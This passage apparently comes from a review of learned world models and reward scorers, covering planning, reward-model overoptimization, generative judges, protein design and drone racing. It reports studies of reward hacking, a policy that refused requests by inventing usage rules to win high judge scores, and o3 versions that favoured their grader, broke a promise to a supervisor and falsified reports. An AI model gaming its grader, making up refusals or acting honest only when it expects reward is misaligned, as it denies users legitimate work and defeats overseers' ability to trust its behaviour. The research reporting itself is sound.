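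The errors were larger for other behavior. He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) from a given position and sorted the sequences by how likely the current policy was to choose them. The model's reward estimates were worse for less likely sequences. They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models made large errors about these policies, which were mostly much better than the ones the models had learned from. This problem was less pronounced in Breakout, possibly because the test there covered only five steps.

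He and colleagues then tested how the errors affect planning. MuZero's search is normally guided by a *policy prior*, a network trained to suggest the moves that earlier searches favored. They removed the policy prior, so that the search tried all actions evenly, and replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random continuations inside the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but far less well than the same search with the true rules. The policy prior had been keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model was accurate. This effect resembles the pessimism of MOPO and MOReL, although nobody designed the policy prior for that purpose.

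A world model can underrate good behavior as well as overrate bad behavior, which matters for any attempt to supervise a policy that is better than its predecessors. Suppose the model is trained on recordings of a cautious pilot who always descends slowly. A better pilot descends fast and brakes late, which saves fuel. The model has hardly any data on late braking, so it may well predict a crash, and training would then steer the policy away from the improvement.

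MuZero avoids this problem by improving in small steps. Each new policy differs only slightly from the last, and the real games it plays supply the data the model needs to judge the next one. That works in Go because real games are easy to run and the winner is always clear. MuZero's success gives little support to the idea of fitting a model to human-level behavior once and then using it to train something far better.

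### Refitting the model to the policy's mistakes

Researchers can also deliberately retrain a world model on its planner's attempts, which MuZero does as part of its normal training. This approach goes back to Dyna, a method Richard Sutton proposed in 1991. Sommer and Schilling used it to retrain their world model on the planner's missed grasps. In each round, they recorded 3,600 attempts by their trained planners, mixed these in equal parts with the original expert recordings, and trained the world model a little further. An added penalty kept the model from changing its encoding of images too much.

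An arm that does nothing passes 56% of the trials, so the gain was larger than the raw success rates suggest. Sommer and Schilling therefore also report a "hard" score, the share of the remaining 44 percentage points that a planner achieves on the same trials. Refitting raised this score from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model, LeWorldModel, and from 66.6% to 84.8% with the other, PLDM.

A second round of refitting did not always help. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds for each model and kept the one that did better in separate validation trials. Raw success fell slightly in the second round with LeWorldModel, from 93.0% to 92.8%, but rose with PLDM, from 83.3% to 90.3%. Even before refitting, Sommer and Schilling used real outcomes from 43,200 attempts in the physics engine to decide when to stop each planner's training, though the planner did not train on those outcomes.

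Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tried refitting on a much harder problem, a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The game has 206 moving or fighting units and can last 6,000 time steps, and a team wins by destroying the other's base. The policy trained only inside a world model, in rollouts of 1,400 steps. It then played the real game against the game's strong built-in policy, the same opponent it had faced in training.

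The first policies trained this way won no real games. After changes to the reward and the length of the rollouts, the win rate reached 33.7%, but further training made the policy worse. It repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games, then dropped to between zero and eight within a few updates. The policy was learning to avoid fights because the world model gave too much reward for safely gathering experience points and the training reward included a penalty for dying.

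The measures Kieto checked inside the world model did not reveal this. It compared real wins during one such collapse with the reward in the model, the deaths in the model and several other internal measures, and found only weak correlations (0.37 at most, where 1 would be a perfect match). But real kills and real deaths fell along with real wins, with correlations above 0.8. A developer who watched only the training reward would have seen steady progress.

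Kieto switched to training the world model continuously on the policy's newest real games, removed the penalty for dying, and added a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the version with the best real results so far. A new version replaced this reference only when it won more games on fresh starting conditions. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 real games. Refitting the world model alone accounted for about 9 points of this (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7).

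The world model had been wrong mainly about the policy's own games. On games like those it had trained on, it predicted the right number of destroyed towers. On the policy's games, it predicted 1.79 times the true number, and its forecasts of the heroes' health after 200 steps were worse than assuming no change. After refitting, its predicted count of destroyed towers was within 16% of the truth.

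Some of the remaining errors affected the policy. The refitted model reproduced only 17% of the stuns that occur in real fights, and its heroes died less than half as often as in the real game. The policy won by pressing forward across the whole map, and it rarely coordinated an attack. It stunned an enemy before 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for its opponent. Kieto infers that a policy learns the parts of a game that its world model gets right. The match between the model's errors and the policy's play is some evidence for this, but it comes from one game and one model.

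The wins behind the 70% figure all came on one side of the map. The policy never won on the other side, but neither did the built-in opponent when it played against itself. On the favorable side, that opponent won every game against itself, in less than half the time the policy took. The policy never trained directly on a real game, but the project played about 46,000 of them, mostly to decide which version to keep, so the world model was hardly a substitute for real outcomes.

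### Better predictions, worse policies

Retraining a world model on new data can also make it worse for training policies, even when its predictions improve. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a published world model for a four-legged robot, treating the physics engine MuJoCo as reality. Singh made 18 copies of the model and trained each a little further on data from the engine. All 18 then predicted the engine's behavior better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. Twenty training steps at the original learning rate were enough to stop a model that had produced walking policies from doing so.

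World models that Singh trained from scratch did no better. Every policy trained in them made the robot fall over or stand still, even when the model predicted the engine's next step more accurately than the original did. These models were trained on about 8,000 recorded steps, while the original's developers report using 6 million. The recordings also showed only steady trotting and no falls, which left almost nothing to train the predictor that determines whether the robot has fallen during policy training.

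The contrast with refitting probably depends on which errors the new data correct. Sommer and Schilling and Kieto both added recordings of the policy that was exploiting the model, so the new data covered the errors the policy relied on. But Singh's result comes from one robot and one gait, and it does not establish this explanation.

How far ahead a model is tested also matters. Singh compared models trained to predict one step at a time with models trained on their own multi-step predictions. The one-step models were more accurate one step ahead, but after 100 steps, or two seconds, their error was 2.6 times as large as that of the multi-step models. Policies for this robot train on rollouts of about that length, so a developer who checked only the next step would have chosen the wrong model.

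Prediction errors can also be harmless. *Learning from World Feedback* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026; not the Wang who co-wrote the hallucination study with Hansen), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared four world models for a simulated robot that crosses a room full of obstacles. One model had half the prediction error of another, yet the robot did equally well with both. The proposed explanation is that a planner only compares candidate routes, so if something hidden from the robot shifts the predictions for all routes by the same amount, the best route is still ranked first. The size of a model's error is therefore of little use for judging the model unless one also knows whether the error differs between the options being compared.

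### Warnings from inside the model

Kieto's and Singh's results suggest that real trials are indispensable. But real trials are expensive, so it would help to have signs of where a world model is likely to be wrong. Hansen and Wang looked for such signs in their 200-task world model, which has 350 million parameters, and held out ten more tasks. They could run the true simulator for every task, so they could compare each predicted video with the actual outcome.

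They tested three warning signals, none of which needs labeled examples of failure:

- *Re-encoding error.* The model works with a compressed code for each image. Hansen and Wang turned a predicted code into a picture, compressed the picture again and measured how far the new code had moved. A scene unlike anything in the training data tends not to survive the round trip.
- *Instability.* The model builds each prediction in several passes, starting from noise. If its estimate of the final result keeps jumping about between passes, the situation and the action probably tell it little about what comes next.
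- *Disagreement between runs.* The same situation and action, started from different noise, should lead to similar predictions. A wide spread suggests thin data.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divided each by the usual amount of motion in the task. The corrected signals tracked the true error of the predicted videos closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.80. They were little better than the amount of motion alone at identifying videos that were worse than a frozen picture. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94, and motion alone scored 0.93. They improved more on motion at detecting cases where the model ignored the robot's action, scoring between 0.87 and 0.89, compared with 0.80 for motion.

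Hansen and Wang also tried two ways of improving coverage. The first, which needs no new recordings, was to draw training examples equally from every task. They did this because the 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 with the least supplied only 0.7%. The predicted videos improved by 0.88 decibels, which corresponds to cutting the squared error by roughly a fifth.

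The second way was to collect new data where the warnings were strongest. For each of the ten unseen tasks, the system searched for movements that the model seemed likely to get wrong, carried them out in the simulator and recorded 50 attempts. A planner using the retrained model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.276 without new data and 0.362 with the same number of recordings from experts or human players. The new data thus gave a bit more than half the improvement that expert data gave, and collecting it required no expert.

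Data from random movements had a stranger effect. They turned predictions far worse than a frozen picture into predictions clearly better than one, yet the planner's score fell to 0.228. As with Singh's walking robot, the predictions got better and the behavior got worse. (Each score rests on only three attempts per task, so some of these differences may be noise.)

Wang put a warning signal to a different use and got a discouraging result. The robot had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed with lidar, a device that measures distances with laser beams. At each step, a planner compared 50 candidate routes and picked the one that ended nearest the goal, minus a penalty for risk. When Wang based the penalty on disagreement between world models, in the manner of MOPO, collisions rose from 26% of runs without a penalty to 34% with a strong one. Three other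 penalties, using the same planner and world model, reduced them:

| Basis of the penalty | Collisions with a strong penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Disagreement between world models | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past crashes | 14% |
| Predicted time until an obstacle is close | 11% |
| Smallest predicted distance to an obstacle | 1% |

With 200 runs per setting, the 8-point rise could be chance (a simple comparison gives a probability of about 8%). But the experiment does show that penalizing disagreement failed to make the robot safer, while much simpler signals succeeded.

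Across all the places the robot visited, the models' disagreement had almost no relation to how near the robot was to an obstacle (a correlation of 0.11). The relation was weak near fixed obstacles (0.21) and slightly negative near moving ones. Once the lidar has detected a moving obstacle, its path is easy to predict, so the models agree about it. They disagree most in open areas with little data, where there is nothing to hit. A penalty on disagreement can therefore push the robot out of empty space and toward obstacles.

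These findings don't contradict those of Hansen and Wang, who tested whether warning signals indicate a wrong prediction, whereas Wang tested whether one indicates a bad outcome. A model can predict with confidence, and correctly, that the robot is about to hit something. Predicting a collision is different from judging it to be bad, and the design of Wang's planner makes this especially clear. Without a penalty, the planner's score counts only the distance to the goal and the effort of moving, and ignores collisions. Disagreement therefore had to substitute for the missing value judgment. In MOPO, it only corrects a reward that is already supposed to count collisions.

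The two studies also differ in the consequences of a false alarm, which wastes one recording when warnings are used to choose what data to collect, but may send a robot somewhere more dangerous when they are used to steer it. Wang limits the negative result to settings where the robot cannot observe everything and a small change in movement can cause a crash, which describes much of the real world. Wang reports that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly when neither condition holds.

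The successful penalties also relied on human judgment about what counts as failure. The best one measures the distance between the robot's predicted position and the obstacles' last observed positions, which works because the designer already knew that the robot should avoid hitting obstacles. The collision predictor needs less of that knowledge, but it learned from about 50,000 steps labeled by whether a crash followed. Someone had to decide that crashes count as failures, and the robot had to crash some of the time to provide examples.

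Disagreement between predictors is an incomplete measure even of prediction error. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a widely used type of world model that predicts compressed images. Disagreement caught errors over a single step but missed much of the error that builds up over a long rollout. The predictions tended to drift back toward familiar situations, where the predictors agree, while the real environment moved elsewhere. A policy penalized for disagreement would then get the lowest penalties where the predictions were furthest from the real environment.

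Singh found a different weakness in the walking robot's world model. Disagreement ranked the errors very well even after 100 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it badly understated their size. With accurate estimates, about 68% of real outcomes would have fallen within one predicted standard deviation, but only 4.6% did. This is a problem for pessimistic training because MOPO's guarantee requires an estimate that is never smaller than the true error. Rescaling the estimates separately for each horizon partly fixed this, but finding the right scale again requires recordings of what really happened.

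## Learned scorers trained on human preferences and on physical measurements

The collision predictor in Wang's obstacle experiment learned from recorded crashes, whereas most reward models for language models have learned from human preferences. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then trains on its scores. The theorems show that a policy can over-optimize against such a model, but not at what point this begins. Finding that point requires a true score at every stage of training, and getting those scores from human raters is too expensive.

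### A large model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels by replacing people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

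One of their two methods was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the answer with the highest proxy score wins. A larger n means stronger optimization, and it moves the winning answers further from what the policy usually writes. The KL divergence between the two is log n − (n−1)/n. With d for the square root of this divergence, and with the starting policy's average set to zero, the gold score followed

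$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

Here a sets how fast the true score rises at first, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors catch up. Take the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| Answers per prompt (rounded) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from six gives three quarters of the possible gain. Choosing from 22,000 gives no more than that, and choosing from 24 million gives no gain at all. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, as the training reward did in Kieto's battle game. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

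For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(a − b·log d), with different values of a and b. This curve falls more gently after its peak, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, compared with twice for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence to achieve the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

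Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality would not make the curve turn down, as in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labeled pairs, the scorer may keep rewarding length when answers are already too long.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, limiting how far the policy diverged without improving the gold score at any given divergence.

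Gao and colleagues also estimated the value of refitting. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. If a and b stay the same in every round, the gains add up to

$$d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

Refitting thus adds b·d·log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. They did not test this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern, in which retraining on updated human feedback slows over-optimization but the improvement shrinks with each round.

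Adjusting the policy directly on human comparisons, without a reward model, does not help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that do this, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the ground truth. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

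### More labels, more scorers and more reasoning

The 2022 experiments gave no clear rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the largest attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

K matters because a policy that must stay close to its starting point can't improve much. The log M comes from treating the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and even the best of many draws lies only a few standard deviations above the average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that K should grow with log M, because a smaller K wastes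 labels and a larger one risks over-optimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. With clean labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak score. It still fitted well when noise had changed a third of the labels. (For the smallest proxy, plain log M did about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.)

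In the theory, a comparison between two answers gives no information about any third answer. Real scorers do generalize, and the experiment tested them on prompts they had not seen in training. The gain still grew slowly, which makes collecting more of the same labels a less promising way to fix a scorer.

A 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded that ensembles of scorers "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Scorers trained on the same labels can share a mistake, as can world models trained on the same recordings.

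Many newer reward models are language models that read two answers and write a verdict, and some reason in writing first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared models that reason first with models that don't, using creative writing. Its gold model learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the more upvoted story in each pair counted as better. The gold model then labeled story pairs to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which were used to train policies to write stories.

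On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that gave only a verdict, at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two out of three direct comparisons. One reasoning judge matched the gold model on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

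Using a larger judge helped more reliably. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, increasing the size of a verdict-only judge from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the peak Elo rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Among reasoning judges, size helped less consistently, and the one with 8 billion parameters slightly outperformed the one with 14 billion.

Whether readers would prefer the winning stories is much less clear. Like the verdict-only judges, the gold model gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share their preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the ones from verdict-only judges 42 times, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the higher gold score opened with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so reasoning itself may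 not be the cause of the difference between them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Policies trained by judges without reasoning showed the familiar rise and fall in gold scores, while policies trained by reasoning judges achieved very high gold scores. But the latter's answers were bad. One policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage rule that the request supposedly broke, and add a note saying that the refusal was appropriate. The gold model and GPT-4.1, the judge for a popular benchmark, both gave these responses high scores. In creative writing, a policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model.

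The two studies may disagree because of how the judges learned to reason. Liu, Yu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold model's written reasoning, and this step proved essential. The creative-writing study had no such reasoning for its judges to imitate. The tasks and training algorithms also differed, so this is only a guess.

The invented rules also reveal a weakness in using a gold model at all. The over-optimization curve shows where the proxy and the gold model diverge. If a policy exploits an error that both make, both scores rise and the curve shows no sign of a problem. Gao and colleagues had warned that their formulas might fail once policies could manipulate the scorer, which they did not expect of the models they were using. Four years later a small model did manipulate the scorer, and someone noticed only by reading its answers.

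### Scoring work that is harder than the labels

To supervise work beyond human judgment, a scorer has to be right about answers that its labelers could not assess. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* with competition mathematics problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, then used them to score attempts at levels 4 and 5, for which they provided only the questions. The best reward models judged every step of a solution as well as its final answer.

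The scorers remained useful on the harder problems. A 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% right on a test covering all five levels when it wrote 1,024 solutions per problem and a scorer helped choose among them. Without a scorer, models of that size trained on the easy levels got at most 46.0% by majority vote among 256 solutions. Reinforcement learning against an easy-level scorer also worked, and in some cases it beat training on all five levels, whether that training imitated solutions or rewarded correct final answers.

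This is evidence that a scorer can generalize past its labels, but mathematics is a favorable case. Dividing both sides of an equation by zero is wrong for the same reason in easy and hard problems, so a scorer that has learned to check steps can apply much the same rules to both. The problems also had answer keys, so Sun and colleagues could confirm that the scorers were right.

Research proposals have neither advantage. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with up to four years of experience in the field rated them. Four of them rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that a researcher preferred.

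The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. With so few pairs, 60% is only narrowly above the range that guessing would produce, and every other model fell within that range. Large advances in mathematics and coding have evidently not led to similar advances in this kind of judgment. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but did not consistently help the other models.

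Some of the errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

The human labels are a problem too. Baig and colleagues found that two researchers' first ratings favored the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, so a scorer trained on such ratings would learn something close to noise. Agreement reached 68% after discussion, but only for ratings in which the researchers were highly confident. The benchmark keeps only those confident ratings, and only pairs rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases.

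Even perfect agreement would show only what researchers like. The ratings don't measure whether a finished project taught anyone anything. To find out, a funder could run both projects and compare the results, or ask the raters again afterwards. Asking again is a form of hindsight feedback, which later work has tried with language agents.

### Policies that aim at the grader

The policies described so far could have exploited their scorers by accident, by repeating whatever earned a high score. A policy may also learn that there is a grader and try to work out what it rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high grade and a model that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

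Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that the developer's leadership prefers single ones. The other learns the reverse. Both then write code, and if each uses the marks it thinks the grader likes, the model is siding with its grader. The researchers instill these beliefs through training because a capable model that reads such a preference in its prompt may recognize a test and behave accordingly.

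They first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. It mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four groups of tasks. The original model had favored the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome that.

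Højmark and colleagues then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend toward siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

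In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and then got a programming task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents, so the change in its behavior came from the belief that honesty pays. It could therefore look very honest in a test where it expected the grader to reward honesty, and the result would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

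The versions tested never became products, and o3 is now an old model. But the pressure that seems to cause reward-seeking remains, since guessing what the grader will favor helps a model score well in almost any training task. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had a similar impression of a current model, writing in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may differ from what the user meant.

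Label quality matters more when a policy seeks reward. A policy that models its scorer can search for the scorer's errors, rather than finding them only by chance as a policy that repeats what worked would. If the score comes from a model of human approval, the reward-seeking policy has reason to learn what people approve of, including what they approve of by mistake.

### Proteins, where a laboratory can check the score

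Protein designers also optimize against a learned scorer, but they can find out afterwards whether it was right. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a certain shape. A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell's surface, and can block it or mark it for attack. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, so a chain of 80 has about 10^104 possible sequences. No expert can tell from a new sequence whether the protein will bind.

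DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned mainly from structures that laboratories had measured, and it also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is. Protein designers use this confidence as a score, because a new protein is more likely to bind to its target when AlphaFold predicts with high confidence that it will.

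*One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel et al., 2025) describes a system that designs proteins to bind a target. BindCraft starts with a random sequence, and AlphaFold predicts how that protein and the target would fit together. BindCraft then works backward through AlphaFold's network to calculate which changes to the sequence would raise the score, makes them, and repeats this many times. It is optimizing against a frozen scorer, much like the planner training that led a robot arm to miss the cube.

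A scorer trained on physical measurements can go wrong in the same way. Earlier designers who optimized sequences directly against AlphaFold got proteins with excellent scores, but many of them clumped together when produced in bacteria. In 2022, Dauparas and colleagues rescued some of these failed designs with ProteinMPNN, a network that had learned from measured structures which sequences go with which shapes. They kept the shapes that AlphaFold had helped to find and used ProteinMPNN to replace the odd sequences that had scored so well.

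BindCraft includes this step. ProteinMPNN rewrites the sequence except where the protein touches the target, and each design then has to pass filters that the original search did not use. One is a version of AlphaFold trained only on single proteins, so it is less likely to predict binding where there is none. Another is Rosetta, a program that estimates physical properties such as the energy of the contact. The filters are only partly independent of the search, because the versions of AlphaFold used in each share a design and much of their training data. A designer who keeps the best of 150 candidates by a filter's score is also optimizing against that filter, as strongly as in the middle row of the earlier table.

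Laboratory tests then show how many of the high-scoring designs actually bind. For BindCraft, between 10% and 100% of the tested designs bound, depending on the target. Bennett and colleagues had found in 2023 that using AlphaFold or a similar network to filter designs from an older, physics-based method raised the success rate almost tenfold. In 2025, Overath and colleagues pooled results for 3,766 designed binders and 15 targets, and found that about 12% of the binders worked. These rates are hard to compare, since some targets are much easier than others and laboratories set different thresholds for success. Still, even filtered designs often fail, and experiments are needed to find out which ones do.

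Unlike human preferences, binding tests can label protein sequences that no expert could judge, because the result doesn't depend on anyone understanding the design. In a common version, a technician attaches the target to a sensor, washes the designed protein over it, and records how much sticks and how quickly it comes off. Another laboratory can repeat the measurement, whereas the researchers who rated safety proposals initially agreed about as often as chance would predict. An invented usage rule would not change the sensor's reading. And because the sensor is not another neural network trained on similar data, it is unlikely to share AlphaFold's errors, whereas a gold model may share its proxy's.

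Binding tests also have flaws. A protein that sticks to everything looks like an excellent binder, so careful laboratories also test it against unrelated proteins. Binding tests are slower than collecting a human rating, and a laboratory must make each protein before testing it. They also measure only binding, and a strong binder can still be useless or harmful as a medicine. Other experiments can measure its toxicity, but they can't determine how much toxicity a patient should accept in exchange for a longer life.

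## Controllers trained in simulation that outperformed people

A race or a table-tennis match measures a policy as objectively as a binding test measures a protein, and it gives the answer much sooner. Several teams have entered such contests with policies that practiced almost entirely in simulation. Their simulators were mostly not world models of the kind described so far, in which a network learns all of the dynamics from recordings. They combined equations written by people with a learned correction:

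$$\text{prediction}=\text{physics}+\text{learned correction}$$

Engineers call the correction a *residual model* because they fit it to the residuals, the differences between what the equations predict and what instruments measure. The equations give reasonable answers even in situations nobody has recorded. The residual model covers effects that are hard to derive, such as the grip of rubber on a spinning ball. The cases below come from drone racing, table tennis and nuclear fusion, and the learned part of the simulator is largest in fusion.

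### Swift and its 50 seconds of real flight

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through gates at more than 100 km/h while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) introduced Swift, the first autonomous robot to reach the level of human champions in a physical sport. Swift relied on its own camera and motion sensors. It raced three champions on an indoor track with seven gates and 75-meter laps, and the first drone to finish three laps won.

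Most of the simulator consisted of hand-written equations for the drone's motion, the lift of each propeller, the motors, the battery and the software that turns steering commands into motor speeds. Drag and similar forces are hard to derive, so Kaufmann and colleagues fitted a simple formula for them to flights on the track. They measured these flights with a motion-capture system, which uses cameras around the hall to record a drone's exact position. They then trained the policy, a network with two layers of 128 units, in the simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

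Next, the team flew this policy on the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in all, and compared the recordings with the simulation. They found two kinds of error and modeled each differently:

- *Errors in the drone's motion* were nearly the same every time the drone repeated a maneuver. For any moment in the simulation, the residual model looks up the five most similar recorded moments and uses their errors to correct the acceleration. This method is called nearest-neighbor regression, and it needed only 800 to 1,000 recorded moments.
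- *Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, speed and orientation* differed from flight to flight, because motion blur makes the estimate drift. Here the team used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that produces many smooth curves consistent with a few measurements. Each simulated flight draws a new curve, so the policy practices with drift that builds up gradually, as it does in a real flight.

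The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried a second round of recording and retraining, but it changed lap times in simulation by only about 0.02 seconds. Kieto's battle game, by contrast, needed continuous refitting. The drone probably needed only one round because it flies through much the same situations on a fixed track, so the first recordings already cover most of what a slightly better policy will meet.

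People set the reward, which gave the policy points for approaching the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view and issuing smooth commands, and took points away for crashing. This was a good proxy for winning, but only a proxy, because it did not depend on the opponent. Swift therefore flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, while human pilots with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

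Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. Four of its ten losses followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. It took tighter turns than the champions and turned toward the next gate later than they did, so it was not just copying human technique.

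To test how much the corrections mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with three alternatives: a policy trained without corrections, a policy trained with random variations in the physics and sensor readings, and a controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. With simplified physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, all of the controllers finished the track, and the one following the precomputed path had the fastest lap. With more realistic physics or realistic sensor errors, Swift slowed down only a little while none of the alternatives completed a single lap, so the ranking from the simple simulation was wrong.

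This comparison favors Swift, because the sensor errors in the test came from the same model Swift had trained with. The alternatives got further around the track when the team gave them that model too, but only Swift finished reliably.

The corrections hold only for the conditions in which the team recorded them. Swift's vision system depends on the track looking as it did in training, so a change in lighting can make it fail. Human pilots cope well with such changes. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest recording in more varied conditions. Swift also never learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can do if the drone still flies.

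### MonoRace and random variation

Swift's team needed motion capture to measure its errors. A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 ruled this out by banning external tracking and allowing each drone only one camera and a motion sensor. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology, which also beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its best official time for two laps in that tournament was 16.59 seconds, against 19.14 for the fastest human. (In the final, neither drone has a recorded finishing time.)

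MonoRace's simulator had no residual model. Bahnam and colleagues wrote equations for the drone and fitted their 30 or so parameters to recordings of fast flights. At the start of each simulated flight, they changed every parameter at random, in most cases by up to 40% or 50% in either direction, a method called *domain randomization*. A policy that can fly all these simulated drones has a good chance of flying the real one, even if nobody knows its exact parameters. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly added randomness to their Doom game, which kept the controller from relying on any single error of the model.

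Randomly varying the simulator worked for MonoRace but failed in Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison, possibly because they varied a simplified simulator, while MonoRace's variations were centered on values measured in fast flight. The forces on MonoRace's fastest lap still sometimes differed by more than 30% from those the basic model predicted, but the drone stayed stable.

The team trained six policies, from fast and risky (M16) to slow and safe (M23), and flew all of them on the real track. They also ran each one 100 times in simulation.

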